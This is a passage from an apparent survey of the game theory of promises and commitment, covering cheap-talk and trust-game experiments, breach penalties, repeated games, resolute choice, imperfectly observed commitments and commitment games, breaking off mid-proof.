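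Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's claim on 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. In his stag hunts, two stag hunters got 90 pesetas each, about 60 US cents, and two rabbit hunters got 70 each. If one player hunted stag and the other rabbit, the rabbit hunter got 80 and the stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. The version with 0 is Aumann's game with the payoffs multiplied by ten. Participants played ten rounds with randomly drawn partners. In each round, one member of the pair marked his intended move on a slip, the other read it, and then both chose. In some sessions the sender had to choose his move before writing the message, and in others nobody sent messages. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to see whether people would keep to a statement simply because they had written it.

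| | Senders who announced the efficient move | Of these, senders who actually chose it | Pairs in which both chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt, message before choice** | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| **Stag hunt, choice before message** | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| **Stag hunt, no messages** | – | – | 16% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice** | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Messages worked very well in the stag hunt and hardly at all in the prisoner's dilemma, where almost everybody who promised to cooperate broke the promise. The results also support Farrell's claim that the order matters, though the evidence for this is weaker. Six groups of six people played a version in which the choice came before the message. Two of these groups nearly always hunted stag, two soon gave it up, and two were still divided at the end. If each group counts as a single observation, the results differ significantly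 from those with the message first, but not from those with no messages.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an experiment with 160 volunteers in Manchester. Players announced their intentions by computer and met a new opponent in each of ten rounds. In one game, two players who both chose Red earned 1,000 points each. Blue earned 800 whatever the other player did, and a lone Red player got nothing. A player who intended to choose Blue therefore had no reason to mislead the other. When both players announced Red, both then chose it 137 times out of 148. In the second game, which had the structure of Aumann's example, Blue earned 700 if the other player chose Blue and 900 if the other chose Red, so a Blue player now wanted the other to choose Red. Players announced Red about as often as before, but when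 both announced it, both then chose it only 32 times out of 130.

In the second game, as in Aumann's, Red is worth choosing only if the other player chooses it with a probability above 7/8. In Manchester, players chose Red about half the time after both had announced it, so Red earned about 500 points on average and Blue about 800. In Barcelona, 94 per cent of the people who received a "stag" message hunted stag, which is above 7/8, so stag was the better choice. In each city, players did well if they trusted the announcements as much as their partners' behaviour justified, as one would expect if talk selects between two equilibria.

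The two experiments do not show why people in Barcelona trusted each other more. The payoffs were not the reason, because 84 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome when Charness ran Clark and colleagues' second game with his own method. He suggests that announcements may be harder to interpret when both players make them at once, that players may take a written message more seriously than one on a screen, or that the two groups of participants may have had different expectations of other people.

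Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which an announcement of Red passes both tests. Two Reds still paid 1,000 each, but Blue now paid 900 against Blue and only 700 against Red, so a player who meant to choose Blue wanted the other to know it. Only about half of the announcements were Red, and most pairs settled on Blue, although in theory talk should have worked best in this game. The safe 900 was so close to 1,000 that many players did not try for more.

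### Why people keep promises that do not bind them

Many experiments have found that non-binding promises change behaviour even in games with a single equilibrium, where they could have no effect if people cared only about their own money. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, cites several of these experiments and Sally's meta-analysis of social-dilemma experiments from 1958 to 1992 as evidence that talk, especially an exchange of promises, greatly increases cooperation.

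Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises in a trust game that participants played only once. Player A chooses Out, which gives both players $5, or In, which lets player B decide. B can then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or choose Roll, which gives him $10 and gives A $12 unless a die comes up 1, in which case she gets nothing. If A ends up with nothing, she can't tell whether B kept the $14 or the die came up 1. A selfish B would keep the $14, so A should choose Out.

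In some sessions, B could first write A a message in his own words. These messages raised the share of pairs in which A chose In and B chose Roll from 20 to 50 per cent, and the share of B players who chose Roll from 44 to 67 per cent. When Out paid each player 7 dollars, so that A had less to gain from trusting B, messages raised the share of pairs choosing In and Roll from 8 to 31 per cent. Messages from A to B made no significant difference.

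Of the B players who promised to roll, 79 per cent did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who could write but made no promise. That gap overstates the effect of promising, because players chose whether to promise, and those who already meant to roll had more reason to promise. Comparing sessions with and without messages is a safer test.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by *guilt aversion*, which means that people dislike giving others less than those others expect. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A assigns to Roll. B then thinks A expects 10τ dollars, and that he will disappoint her by that amount if he keeps the money. If his guilt over each dollar of disappointment is equivalent to losing γ dollars, keeping the money is worth 14 − 10γτ to him and rolling is worth 10, so he rolls if γτ is above 0.4. A player with γ = 0.6 rolls only if τ is above 2/3. If he knows that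 his promise raises A's estimate of the probability of Roll from 1/2 to 3/4, the promise gives him a reason to roll.

When the experimenters asked the B players what the A players had expected, those who had rolled gave higher figures. In the sessions where B could write and Out paid 5, they averaged 73 per cent, against 45 per cent for those who had not rolled. But this does not prove that expectations cause people to roll, because someone who intends to roll may assume that others can predict it.

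Vanberg designed an experiment to separate the effect of a player's own promise from the effect of the other player's expectations. In Jena, 192 students played eight rounds with a new partner each time. Each pair chatted briefly, and then one of them, picked at random, became the decider and faced B's choice from the trust game, with the amounts in euros. Half of the deciders got a new partner before choosing. The deciders knew about the switch, but the recipients did not. A decider with a new partner could read that partner's earlier chat to see whether someone else had promised her a Roll.

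Deciders who had made a promise rolled 73 per cent of the time when they kept their partner, but 54 per cent of the time when they were given a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Recipients couldn't tell the difference, and the two groups of deciders had similar beliefs about what recipients expected, so guilt about expectations does not seem to be the whole explanation. Among deciders with new partners, whether the partner had received a promise made no significant difference.

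Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own word to the person they gave it to. The motive may still be guilt, but guilt about breaking an obligation. Expectations may also matter. Deciders who thought the recipient expected more rolled more often, though this could again reflect people assuming that others can predict them.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the trust game with a double-blind procedure, to check whether people had kept their promises because an outsider might be watching. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. The wording of a promise does seem to matter. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and these promises were much less effective than messages in the players' own words. A fixed dislike of breaking any promise would not predict this difference.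 Perhaps people do not regard a sentence supplied by the experimenter as their own word.

### A moderate dislike of breaking promises

In Vanberg's experiment, a decider gave up 4 euros by rolling. If breaking his promise would have bothered him more than losing 4 euros, the promise bound him even with no fine, deposit or reputation at stake. Deciders who minded less could promise to roll and still keep the money.

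Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, show that people are not necessarily best off when they all strongly dislike breaking their word. In their model, two partners simultaneously promise each other levels of effort between 0 and 1, then choose their actual efforts. A partner who makes effort x while the other makes effort y gets xy − cx²/2, where c is the cost of effort and lies between 1 and 2. If he promised s, he also loses λ(s − x)²/2, where λ measures how much he dislikes breaking his word. This loss is small for a small breach and grows quickly as the breach gets larger.

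If λ is zero, each partner's best reply is y/c, a little less than the other's effort y, so the only equilibrium is for both to do nothing. If λ is positive, the best reply becomes (y + λs)/(c + λ), which lies between y/c and the promise s, so a promise moves a partner's effort part of the way towards it.

Suppose that c = 1.2 and that both partners have the same λ. The model then gives the following results, where the payoff leaves out the discomfort of breaking a promise:

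| λ | Promised effort | Actual effort | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| **1** | 1 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| **2.4** | 1 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If λ is 0.1, promises constrain the partners too little for either to promise any effort. Between about 0.18 and 2.42, both promise full effort, and they deliver more of it as λ rises. At the bottom of this range, each does a little under half of what he promised and gets about 0.09. At the top, each gets 0.34, close to the 0.40 that each would get if both made full effort. Above 2.42, cooperation collapses again. A partner promises a lot because he hopes the other will work harder in response, but the other can't respond much if he is almost unable to depart from his own promise. Choosing a promise is then nearly the same as choosing an effort, so each partner tries to promise slightly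 less than the other, and both end up promising nothing.

Two partners with the right moderate λ can do better on average than a pair in which one commits first. With c = 1.2 and no dislike of breaking promises, a leader who committed to full effort would get 0.23, and the follower would make an effort of 0.83 and get 0.42. Their average of 0.325 is less than the 0.34 in the table. Heller and Sturrock prove that partners with the right λ do better whenever c is below 1.22.

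They also ask which values of λ would survive if people gradually copied those who did better. If c is below 1.25, a population is stable when everyone has the highest λ that still supports full promises, here about 2.42. Someone with a higher λ would end up in matches where nobody made any effort, and someone with a lower λ would do worse because both he and his partner would work less. Heller and Sturrock suggest that this explains why many people dislike breaking promises but will do so if the gain is large enough.

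The result requires that effort cost no more than 1.25, because above that no common value of λ leads both partners to promise effort. Each partner must also know how much the other dislikes breaking his word. Friends and colleagues may know this about each other, but anonymous strangers in a laboratory do not.

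## What makes a promise binding?

A dislike of breaking one's word can make a promise binding when only a few euros are at stake, but larger stakes usually require a stronger reason to keep it. According to Schelling, the maker of a commitment must be unable to reverse it, and the other players must reliably learn of it.

### Taking the move away

The surest way to keep a promise is to make breaking it impossible. The general who burned his bridge needs no court to enforce his promise and nobody to monitor him. But breaking the promise has to stay impossible until the other players have acted. Suppose the general could lay a new bridge in time to retreat, and doing so would lower his payoff by c. He would then lose 3 + c by retreating and still lose 5 by fighting. If c is below 2, he would retreat, so the enemy attacks and the general gains nothing from burning the old bridge.

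A law can also take a move away by making it ineffective. If a seller's agent has no authority to go below a certain price, signing a contract for less does not produce a sale. If the law only fines him for selling too cheaply, the sale still goes through, and he may decide that it is worth the fine.

### Paying for a breach

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma have promised not to defect, and each must pay a penalty f if he does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by keeping his promise and 4 − f by breaking it. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by keeping it and 1 − f by breaking it. In both cases he gains 1 and pays f, so any penalty above 1 makes keeping the promise the dominant choice. With a penalty of 1.5 the game looks like this:

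| | Column keeps his promise | Column breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps his promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **Row breaks it** | 2.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Both players keep their promises and get 3, and neither pays the penalty. This outcome requires both players to be liable for the penalty. If only Row is liable, he cooperates, Column defects, and Row gets 0.

In many games the gain from a breach depends on what the other player does. Suppose mutual defection paid 2 each instead of 1. A player would then gain 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector. With a penalty of 1.5, each player would keep his promise if he expected the other to do so and break it otherwise, so both keeping and both breaking would be equilibria. A penalty above 1 is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but only a penalty above 2 makes keeping the promise best whatever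 the other player does. The penalty must also be larger if a breach may go unpunished, and a court that catches half of all breaches has to double it.

The penalty can be something other than money, such as friends' contempt. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, Alice, a contract lawyer who could hide loopholes in a contract with Bob, promises their friends that she won't. The loopholes would never raise her payoff by more than 3, so the promise binds her if her friends' contempt would lower it by more than 3. Bob then has no reason to insist on a crude, simple contract, and both do better.

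### Losing future dealings

Players who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach without a court. Suppose Row and Column play the original prisoner's dilemma round after round and promise never to defect. If either breaks the promise, both defect in every later round. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of one point in the next round. It is below 1 because people are impatient, or because there may be no next round.

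A player who keeps the promise gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who breaks it gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. The threat to defect for ever is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium, since neither player gains by cooperating alone.

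Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, prove the general version for contracts. If a player gets R per round when both comply, T in the round when he alone breaches, and P per round after both stop complying, then δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P) for compliance to last. The same formula gives how much the two colluding firms described earlier must care about the future. Each earns 18 while both make 3 units, a firm that cheats earns up to 20.25 by making 4.5, and each earns 16 after collusion collapses. So δ must be at least 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53.

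These thresholds assume that a breach is detected immediately. If detection takes k rounds, a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma earns 4 points in each of those rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. With a delay of two rounds δ must be at least 0.58, and with five rounds it must be at least 0.80. If the players know which round is last, cooperation fails in every round. Both defect in the last round because no punishment can follow it. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

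The promise doesn't change the payoffs here. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. So the promise matters as cheap talk does, by leading the players to one equilibrium rather than another.

### Seeing the breach

Courts and wronged partners can punish a broken promise only if they can detect the breach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that almost any kind of outside enforcement requires promises to be *ex post verifiable*, meaning that anyone watching the play can see a breach.

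A promise never to play b meets this test, but a promise to cap its probability does not. If a player who promised to play b at most half the time plays it ten times in a row, either he has broken his promise or an event with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024 has occurred. A court could punish him on that evidence, but it would sometimes punish an honest player. Public randomness solves this problem. If the players toss a coin in front of each other and promise to play b only when it lands heads, everybody can check each move against the coin. Players who are not in the same room can use cryptographic coin tosses instead.

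Promises about motives are harder to check. In some schemes, a player has a representative play the game for him and promises to give this representative goals that differ from his own. To check the promise, the other players would have to see how the representative makes decisions, because the same move can serve many different goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this is possible in some cases, but not when people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their heads.

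### Holding to a plan

The remaining thing that can make a promise binding is the player's own character. Suppose Column first decides whether to make a deal with Row. Without a deal, both get 1. If there is a deal, Column does his part first. Row can then do his part, which gives both players 3, or exploit Column, which gives Row 4 and Column 0. Row does better by exploiting Column. Column foresees this and refuses the deal, so both get 1.

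The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this kind of difficulty a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice looks sensible when the player makes it but the choices together serve him badly. The philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished two ways of facing it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will prefer at each later point and adopts only plans he expects to carry out. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and later follows it because he adopted it. A resolute Row plans to do his part and does it. If Column knows this, he accepts, and both get 3.

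David Gauthier had defended a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His *constrained maximizers* cooperate with people they take to be constrained maximizers too, and defect against everyone else. *Straightforward maximizers* always do what gives them the most utility at the moment. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because it gives a person the highest utility he can practically attain in dealings with others who have it, and that once he has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

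Gauthier did not assume that people can read each other perfectly. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one. In all other meetings both players defect. If a share r of the population is constrained, then with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above

- a constrained maximizer expects 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q,
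- a straightforward maximizer expects 1 + 3rq.

The constrained disposition yields a higher payoff if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(2r), where r is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, p has to be more than twice q. If only one person in ten is, p has to be more than six times q.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined this argument but still found it defective. He wrote that it arguably applies only to one actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. In the formulas above, r stays the same whatever the newcomer decides, so they do not show what would happen if everybody chose a disposition strategically.

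A more common objection concerns the second step of Gauthier's argument. *Sequential rationality* requires each choice to be the best one available when the player makes it. When Row's turn comes, Column has already done his part, so Row gets 4 by exploiting him and 3 by keeping the bargain. The objector can grant that Row was wise to become the sort of person who keeps bargains and still deny that keeping this one is rational. Gauthier and McClennen reply that we should judge a way of choosing by how well it serves the person who uses it, and that resolute players end up with 3 where sophisticated ones get 1. For the theory of promises, the meaning of "rational" matters less than whether Row can hold to a plan against his interest at the time and whether Column knows it.

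Sajja and colleagues, who study how well AI agents negotiate and keep contracts, turn this argument into a theorem with three conditions. Both players must prefer a contract they both keep over no contract, Column must prefer no contract over being exploited, and Column must know Row's plan before he decides whether to accept. If Row plans to exploit him, Column refuses and Row gets 1. If Row plans to comply, Column accepts and Row gets 3, so a resolute Row plans to comply.

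The second condition limits the result. Suppose Row can cut corners in a way that gives him 3.5 and Column 1.5. Column would accept the deal even if he foresaw this, because 1.5 is more than the 1 he gets without a deal. A resolute Row would therefore plan to cut corners. Resolute choice rules out breaches that would make the deal worthless to the other side, but smaller breaches may still need a penalty.

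In a second theorem, Column may accept and then exploit Row. An unconditional promise from Row would invite this, since Column would get 4 instead of the 3 he gets by complying. Row's best plan is to comply if Column does and to defect if he does not. Column then gets 3 by complying and 1 by exploiting. This protection weakens if Column can delay his breach until the end, when Row has nothing left to withhold.

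Both theorems require Column to know Row's plan. Sajja and colleagues suggest that he might infer it from Row's past behavior or, if both players are AI agents, by simulating Row.

### A commitment that others see imperfectly

A commitment usually works only if the other players know of it before they choose. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed how fragile this requirement can be. The payoffs of his example appear in a worked analysis by Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. S stands for the leader's Stackelberg output and for the follower's reply to it, and C stands for the Cournot outputs:

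| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

As in Ishii's game, one of the leader's moves (here C) dominates the other, and the follower wants to match the leader's move. If they choose at the same time, both play C and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays S and gets 5.

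Now suppose that the leader still moves first and can't take his move back, but the follower sees only a signal of that move, which is right 99 times in 100. There is then no equilibrium in which the leader plays S for certain. If there were, the follower would be sure that the leader had played S, so he would treat a signal of C as an error and play S whatever the signal. The leader could then switch to C and get 6 instead of 5.

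If the follower expects C, he plays C whatever the signal, and the leader's best reply is C. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and its outcome is that of the simultaneous game. The argument does not depend on the size of the error, so it holds even if the signal is wrong one time in a million. It fails with a perfect signal, because a reading of C would then prove that the leader had played C, and the follower would respond. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) states that Bagwell assumed finitely many moves and signals, and the same set of possible signals after every move by the leader.

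van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. In his own example there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 0.99. When the follower sees S he plays S, and when he sees C he plays S with probability 0.49. A reading of C is now truly ambiguous. It is equally likely to come from a leader who played S and a faulty signal (0.99 × 0.01) or from a leader who played C and a correct one (0.01 × 0.99), so the follower is willing to mix. The leader expects 4.99 from either move, almost the full 5. As the error shrinks, this equilibrium approaches the Stackelberg outcome.

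Turocy computed all the equilibria of the example. With 99 per cent accuracy there are three: Bagwell's, the one close to Stackelberg, and another in which the leader rarely plays S. The one close to Stackelberg exists as long as the signal is at least 75 per cent accurate. At exactly 75 per cent, a leader facing a follower who always trusts the signal gets 4.5 from either S or C. With a less accurate signal, he would prefer C.

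Theorists have not agreed on which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one close to the Stackelberg outcome. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) simulated and analysed many processes of learning and evolution, and almost all of them allowed for the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the reply to many players. They showed that, except in games with coincidental ties between payoffs, equilibria under slight noise always come close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise. But *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of markets in which this result fails, because the payoff from a commitment depends on prices that other people set.

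Huck and Müller (1998) examined the dispute through a laboratory experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, which was published in a journal in 2000. At Humboldt University in Berlin, 120 economics students played a game with the same structure as Bagwell's. At (S,S) the leader got 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40, and at (C,C) they got 3.20 and 4.80. In the sessions with noise, each leader wrote his move on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which decided whether the signal on the outside would be true or false. The follower wrote his move on the sealed envelope before opening it. Each pair met only once. Another 22 students played the noisiest version for ten rounds instead of five.

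| | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round | Pairs at (S,S), all rounds | Pairs at (C,C), all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No noise** | 75% | 70% | 69% | 22% |
| **1% false signals** | 65% | 95% | 74% | 13% |
| **10% false signals** | 35% | 70% | 47% | 40% |
| **10% false signals, ten rounds** | 27% | 82% | 61% | 24% |

Beginners behaved somewhat as Bagwell's result predicts when the noise was easy to notice, but with experience most leaders went back to S. In Bagwell's equilibrium, followers ignore the signal and play C. In the experiment, followers who saw S played C in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly believed the signal, and leaders learned to rely on that. It is harder to tell whether the players were in van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, because C signals were too rare to show how often followers mixed. The leaders' choices fit that equilibrium,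 but they would also fit if followers were simply in the habit of believing what they saw.

In a later experiment, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002, *Noisy leadership*) showed followers either the leader's exact output or nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see the output, though they did not exploit their advantage fully.

A leader worried about noise can also sign a public contract to pay more than 1 if he plays C. S is then his better move whatever the follower does, so the follower can infer S from the contract without seeing the move. If the follower's view of the contract is also unreliable, Bagwell's argument applies to the signing instead of the move.

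### Backing down at a price

Many promises are only partly binding because people can withdraw them but lose something by doing so. A union leader who publicly demands a large pay rise and then settles for less may lose his job, and a president who backs down from a public demand may lose votes. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, traces the study of such promises from Schelling to two models.

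In Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers simultaneously demand shares of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each bargainer decides whether to stick to his demand or accept what the other has left. He learns what backing down would cost him only after making his demand. Both may find it too costly to back down, and then they lose a deal that each would have preferred to nothing. In Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model, the bargainers know the costs from the start, and the costs grow with the size of the concession. They then reach an efficient agreement, and the one whose cost rises more steeply gets more of the pie.

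Dutta combines Crawford's second stage with Muthoo's costs. In the simplest version, a bargainer who accepts d less than he demanded incurs a cost of k × d. Player 1's share in an equilibrium without mixing lies between k₁/(1 + k₁ + k₂) and (1 + k₁)/(1 + k₁ + k₂), and player 2 gets the rest.

| k₁ | k₂ | Player 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | **1** | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| **3** | **1** | 0.60 to 0.80 |
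| **10** | **10** | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| **30** | **10** | 0.73 to 0.76 |

A bargainer gains by making it harder for himself to back down. As the two bargainers' costs of backing down, k₁ and k₂, both grow, the ratio of their shares approaches k₁/k₂.

Very greedy demands fail because they leave the other side too little to make conceding worthwhile, which helps it commit. Suppose backing down costs each player 1 per unit conceded, and player 1 demands 0.8. Player 2 could take the remaining 0.2, but he does better by demanding 0.5. The demands now exceed the pie by 0.3. If player 2 backed down, he would get 0.2 and pay a cost of 0.3, so he prefers no deal. If player 1 backs down, she gets 0.5 and pays 0.3, which leaves her 0.2. She therefore gives way, and player 2 gets his 0.5.

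### Hidden commitment power

In Dutta's model everybody knows how much the others would lose by backing down, but often only the promisor knows what she would lose. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a borrower who offers an investor an interest rate r. The investor chooses an investment i, which costs him i + i²/2, and the borrower gains 2i from it. She then either repays i + ri or defaults. If she defaults, a court hands her whole endowment to the investor, so she repays only if she owes no more than the endowment is worth. A larger endowment therefore gives her more power to commit.

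An investor who is sure of repayment invests i = r, and the borrower earns r − r². Her earnings are highest at r = 1/2, where she gets 0.25. But she would then owe 0.75, so the offer is credible only if her endowment is worth at least that much. A borrower with an endowment of 0.24 can credibly offer at most r = 0.2, since she would then owe 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. At that rate she earns 0.16.

Now suppose the investor can't see the endowment. If rich borrowers offered 1/2 and investors believed them, a poor borrower would make the same offer, receive 0.5 and default. She would earn 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 instead of 0.16, so investors would distrust the offer. Li proves that in every equilibrium that passes a standard test of reasonable beliefs, every borrower offers 0.2 and earns 0.16, however rich she is and however rare poor borrowers are.

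If rich and poor borrowers settled on some rate in between, which only the rich would repay, the rich would abandon it. Investors would allow for some defaults at that rate and invest less than if they were sure of repayment. A rich borrower could then offer a slightly lower rate. If the investor trusted her, he would invest almost as much as before, and she would save on interest. A poor borrower who means to default would lose by making the same offer, because she would never pay the interest anyway and would receive a slightly smaller investment. Only a borrower who intends to repay would gain from the lower rate, so the investor should trust whoever offers it.

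This last step depends on investors drawing such subtle conclusions from an unexpected offer. The result also concerns a single loan. Earlier work on long relationships, where the value of continuing gives borrowers and employers a reason to keep their promises, found that private information does shape the contract.

If Li is right, evidence about a promisor helps only when it rules out the weakest possibility. If a rating agency could certify that a borrower's endowment is at least 0.39, she could offer 0.3 and earn 0.21. A borrower in the same rating band with an endowment worth twice as much would get the same terms.

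## Which outcomes can players reach by ruling out moves once?

Suppose that commitments are enforceable and that players rule out moves once, simultaneously, as in Renou's commitment games.

### The old equilibria survive

Players can still reach any Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Each player keeps his equilibrium move and rules out all the others. Row can then make only one move, and Column's equilibrium move is already the best reply to it, so Column could not gain by making a different promise. The same goes for Row, and Bade and colleagues point out that the argument works for any number of players. Allowing promises may therefore add good outcomes, but it does not remove bad equilibria.

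Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, found that a bad equilibrium may disappear if ruling out moves slightly lowers a player's payoff. In Ishii's game, (b,b) remains an equilibrium outcome only if Column gives up a. But Row will play b as long as it is available, so Column can play b in reply without promising anything and avoid that loss. Once Column promises nothing, Row gets almost 2 by giving up b, so (a,a) is the only equilibrium outcome left.

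### Temptation and punishment

A pair of promises can bring about an outcome that is not already an equilibrium only if two conditions hold. First, the outcome must be an equilibrium of the game that remains after the promises, so each player must have given up any move he would rather play in response to the other's. Second, no player may gain by announcing a different promise, so for each promise he could switch to, the resulting game must have an equilibrium that gives him no more than he gets now.

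Under the second test, each player must get at least the payoff he could secure by changing his promise if play afterwards always settled on the equilibrium that is worst for him. Renou characterised all the equilibrium payoffs of commitment games, and his main theorem uses a lower bound on payoffs.

Passing one test can make the other harder to pass. Giving up moves removes temptations, but the other players may need those moves to respond to anyone who refuses to promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, Defect is both the temptation and the only punishment. If Column gives it up, Column can't punish Row for keeping it, so Row keeps it. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. A player who is the only one to give up Defect also ends up worse off, so mutual defection is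 the only implementable outcome.

### Two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

If the players meet more than once, they can punish a defection in a later round. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition alone does not help if everybody knows which round is last, because both players then defect throughout. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, cite a 1985 result by Benoît and Krishna that finite repetition does support cooperation if the one-shot game has, for each player, two equilibria with different payoffs. The players can then threaten to finish with the worse one. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so its players cannot make this threat.

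Let Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma twice and add up their payoffs. A move in this longer game is a complete plan for both rounds, including how to react in the second round to what happened in the first. A player can therefore rule out certain reactions. Suppose each promises to cooperate in the second round if both cooperated in the first, and to defect in the second round otherwise. He leaves his first-round choice open. If both make this promise, their first-round choices settle everything:

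| | Column cooperates first | Column defects first |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates first** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Row defects first** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This restricted game has two equilibria, one worth 6 to each player and one worth 2. If both players have promised, they can settle on the first.

If only Column makes a promise, Row will defect in the second round whatever happened in the first. If Row cooperates in the first round, Column gets 5 in total by defecting but only 3 by cooperating, because his promise then forces him to cooperate again while Row defects. If Row defects in the first round, Column gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Column therefore defects from the start, and so does Row, who ends up with 2 instead of 6.

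No other promise gets Row more than 6. To get more, he would have to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second while Column cooperated in both, but a Column who foresaw this would defect in the first round. Both players therefore promise, and both cooperate throughout. Their promises remove the temptation to defect at the end but leave them able to defect at the start. The promises also create the second equilibrium that the one-shot game lacks.

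*Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Faíña-Medín, García-Jurado and Méndez-Naya, 1998) proved that an initial round of promises can sustain cooperation throughout if enough rounds follow. Renou showed that promises can make finitely repeated games efficient even if the one-shot game does not meet Benoît and Krishna's conditions.

*Unilateral Commitments* (Briata, 2010) summarises a more general result that García-Jurado and others published in 2000. Players first restrict their plans and then repeat a one-shot game. For any such game repeated often enough, every outcome that each player strictly prefers to the worst the others can force on him is the result of some Nash equilibrium. Some of these equilibria may rest on empty threats, because the result does not require subgame perfection.

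### Promises about numbers

When firms choose quantities or governments choose tax rates, their moves are points on a scale. Bade and colleagues worked out which outcomes two such players can reach. They assume that each player chooses from an interval and that payoffs change without jumps. They also assume that payoffs are *strictly quasi-concave*, meaning that for any given choice by the other player, a player's payoff rises to a single best point and then falls. A promise is also an interval, with a lower and an upper limit. In the restricted game, each player chooses his ordinary best reply if his promise allows it, and otherwise the limit nearest to it.

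In this setting, at least one player in an implementable profile must be playing his best reply from the original game. The duopoly described earlier shows why. The price is 12 minus total output, and a firm's best reply to an output q is 6 − q/2. If both firms made 3 units, each would earn 18, and their total profit would be as high as possible. But each firm's best reply to 3 is 4.5, so both must have promised to make at most 3.

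Suppose that firm 1 had set its ceiling at 3.1 instead. Firm 2 would then want to make 4.45, but its own ceiling would keep it at 3. Firm 1 would earn 3.1 × 5.9 = 18.29. Since firm 1 gains by loosening its promise, (3,3) is not implementable. The same argument works whenever both players would exceed their limits if they could, because a small relaxation by one doesn't change the other's choice.

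In the two-round prisoner's dilemma neither player plays his best reply, since each would get 7 by defecting only in the last round. Plans for a repeated game don't vary continuously, though, so a player can't loosen his promise slightly. When he drops it, the other player switches from cooperation to defection.

### Four promises to check

A player can choose from infinitely many intervals, so it is impossible to check every pair of promises for a given outcome one by one. Bade and colleagues proved that checking four pairs is enough. They call a pair of promises *simple* if one player keeps a single number x and the other cuts off his own range, from above or from below, at his best reply to x. There are four such pairs for each outcome because either player can keep the single number and the other can cut from either side. An outcome is implementable if and only if one of these four pairs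 brings it about.

The proof has three steps. Take an outcome that some pair of promises brings about.

1. At least one player is on his best reply. Call him the follower and the other the leader.
2. The leader can replace his promise by one that keeps only the number he plays. The follower is already on his best reply to that number, so he has nothing to gain. The leader has no new temptation either, because any gain from abandoning the single number would also have been a gain from abandoning the original promise.
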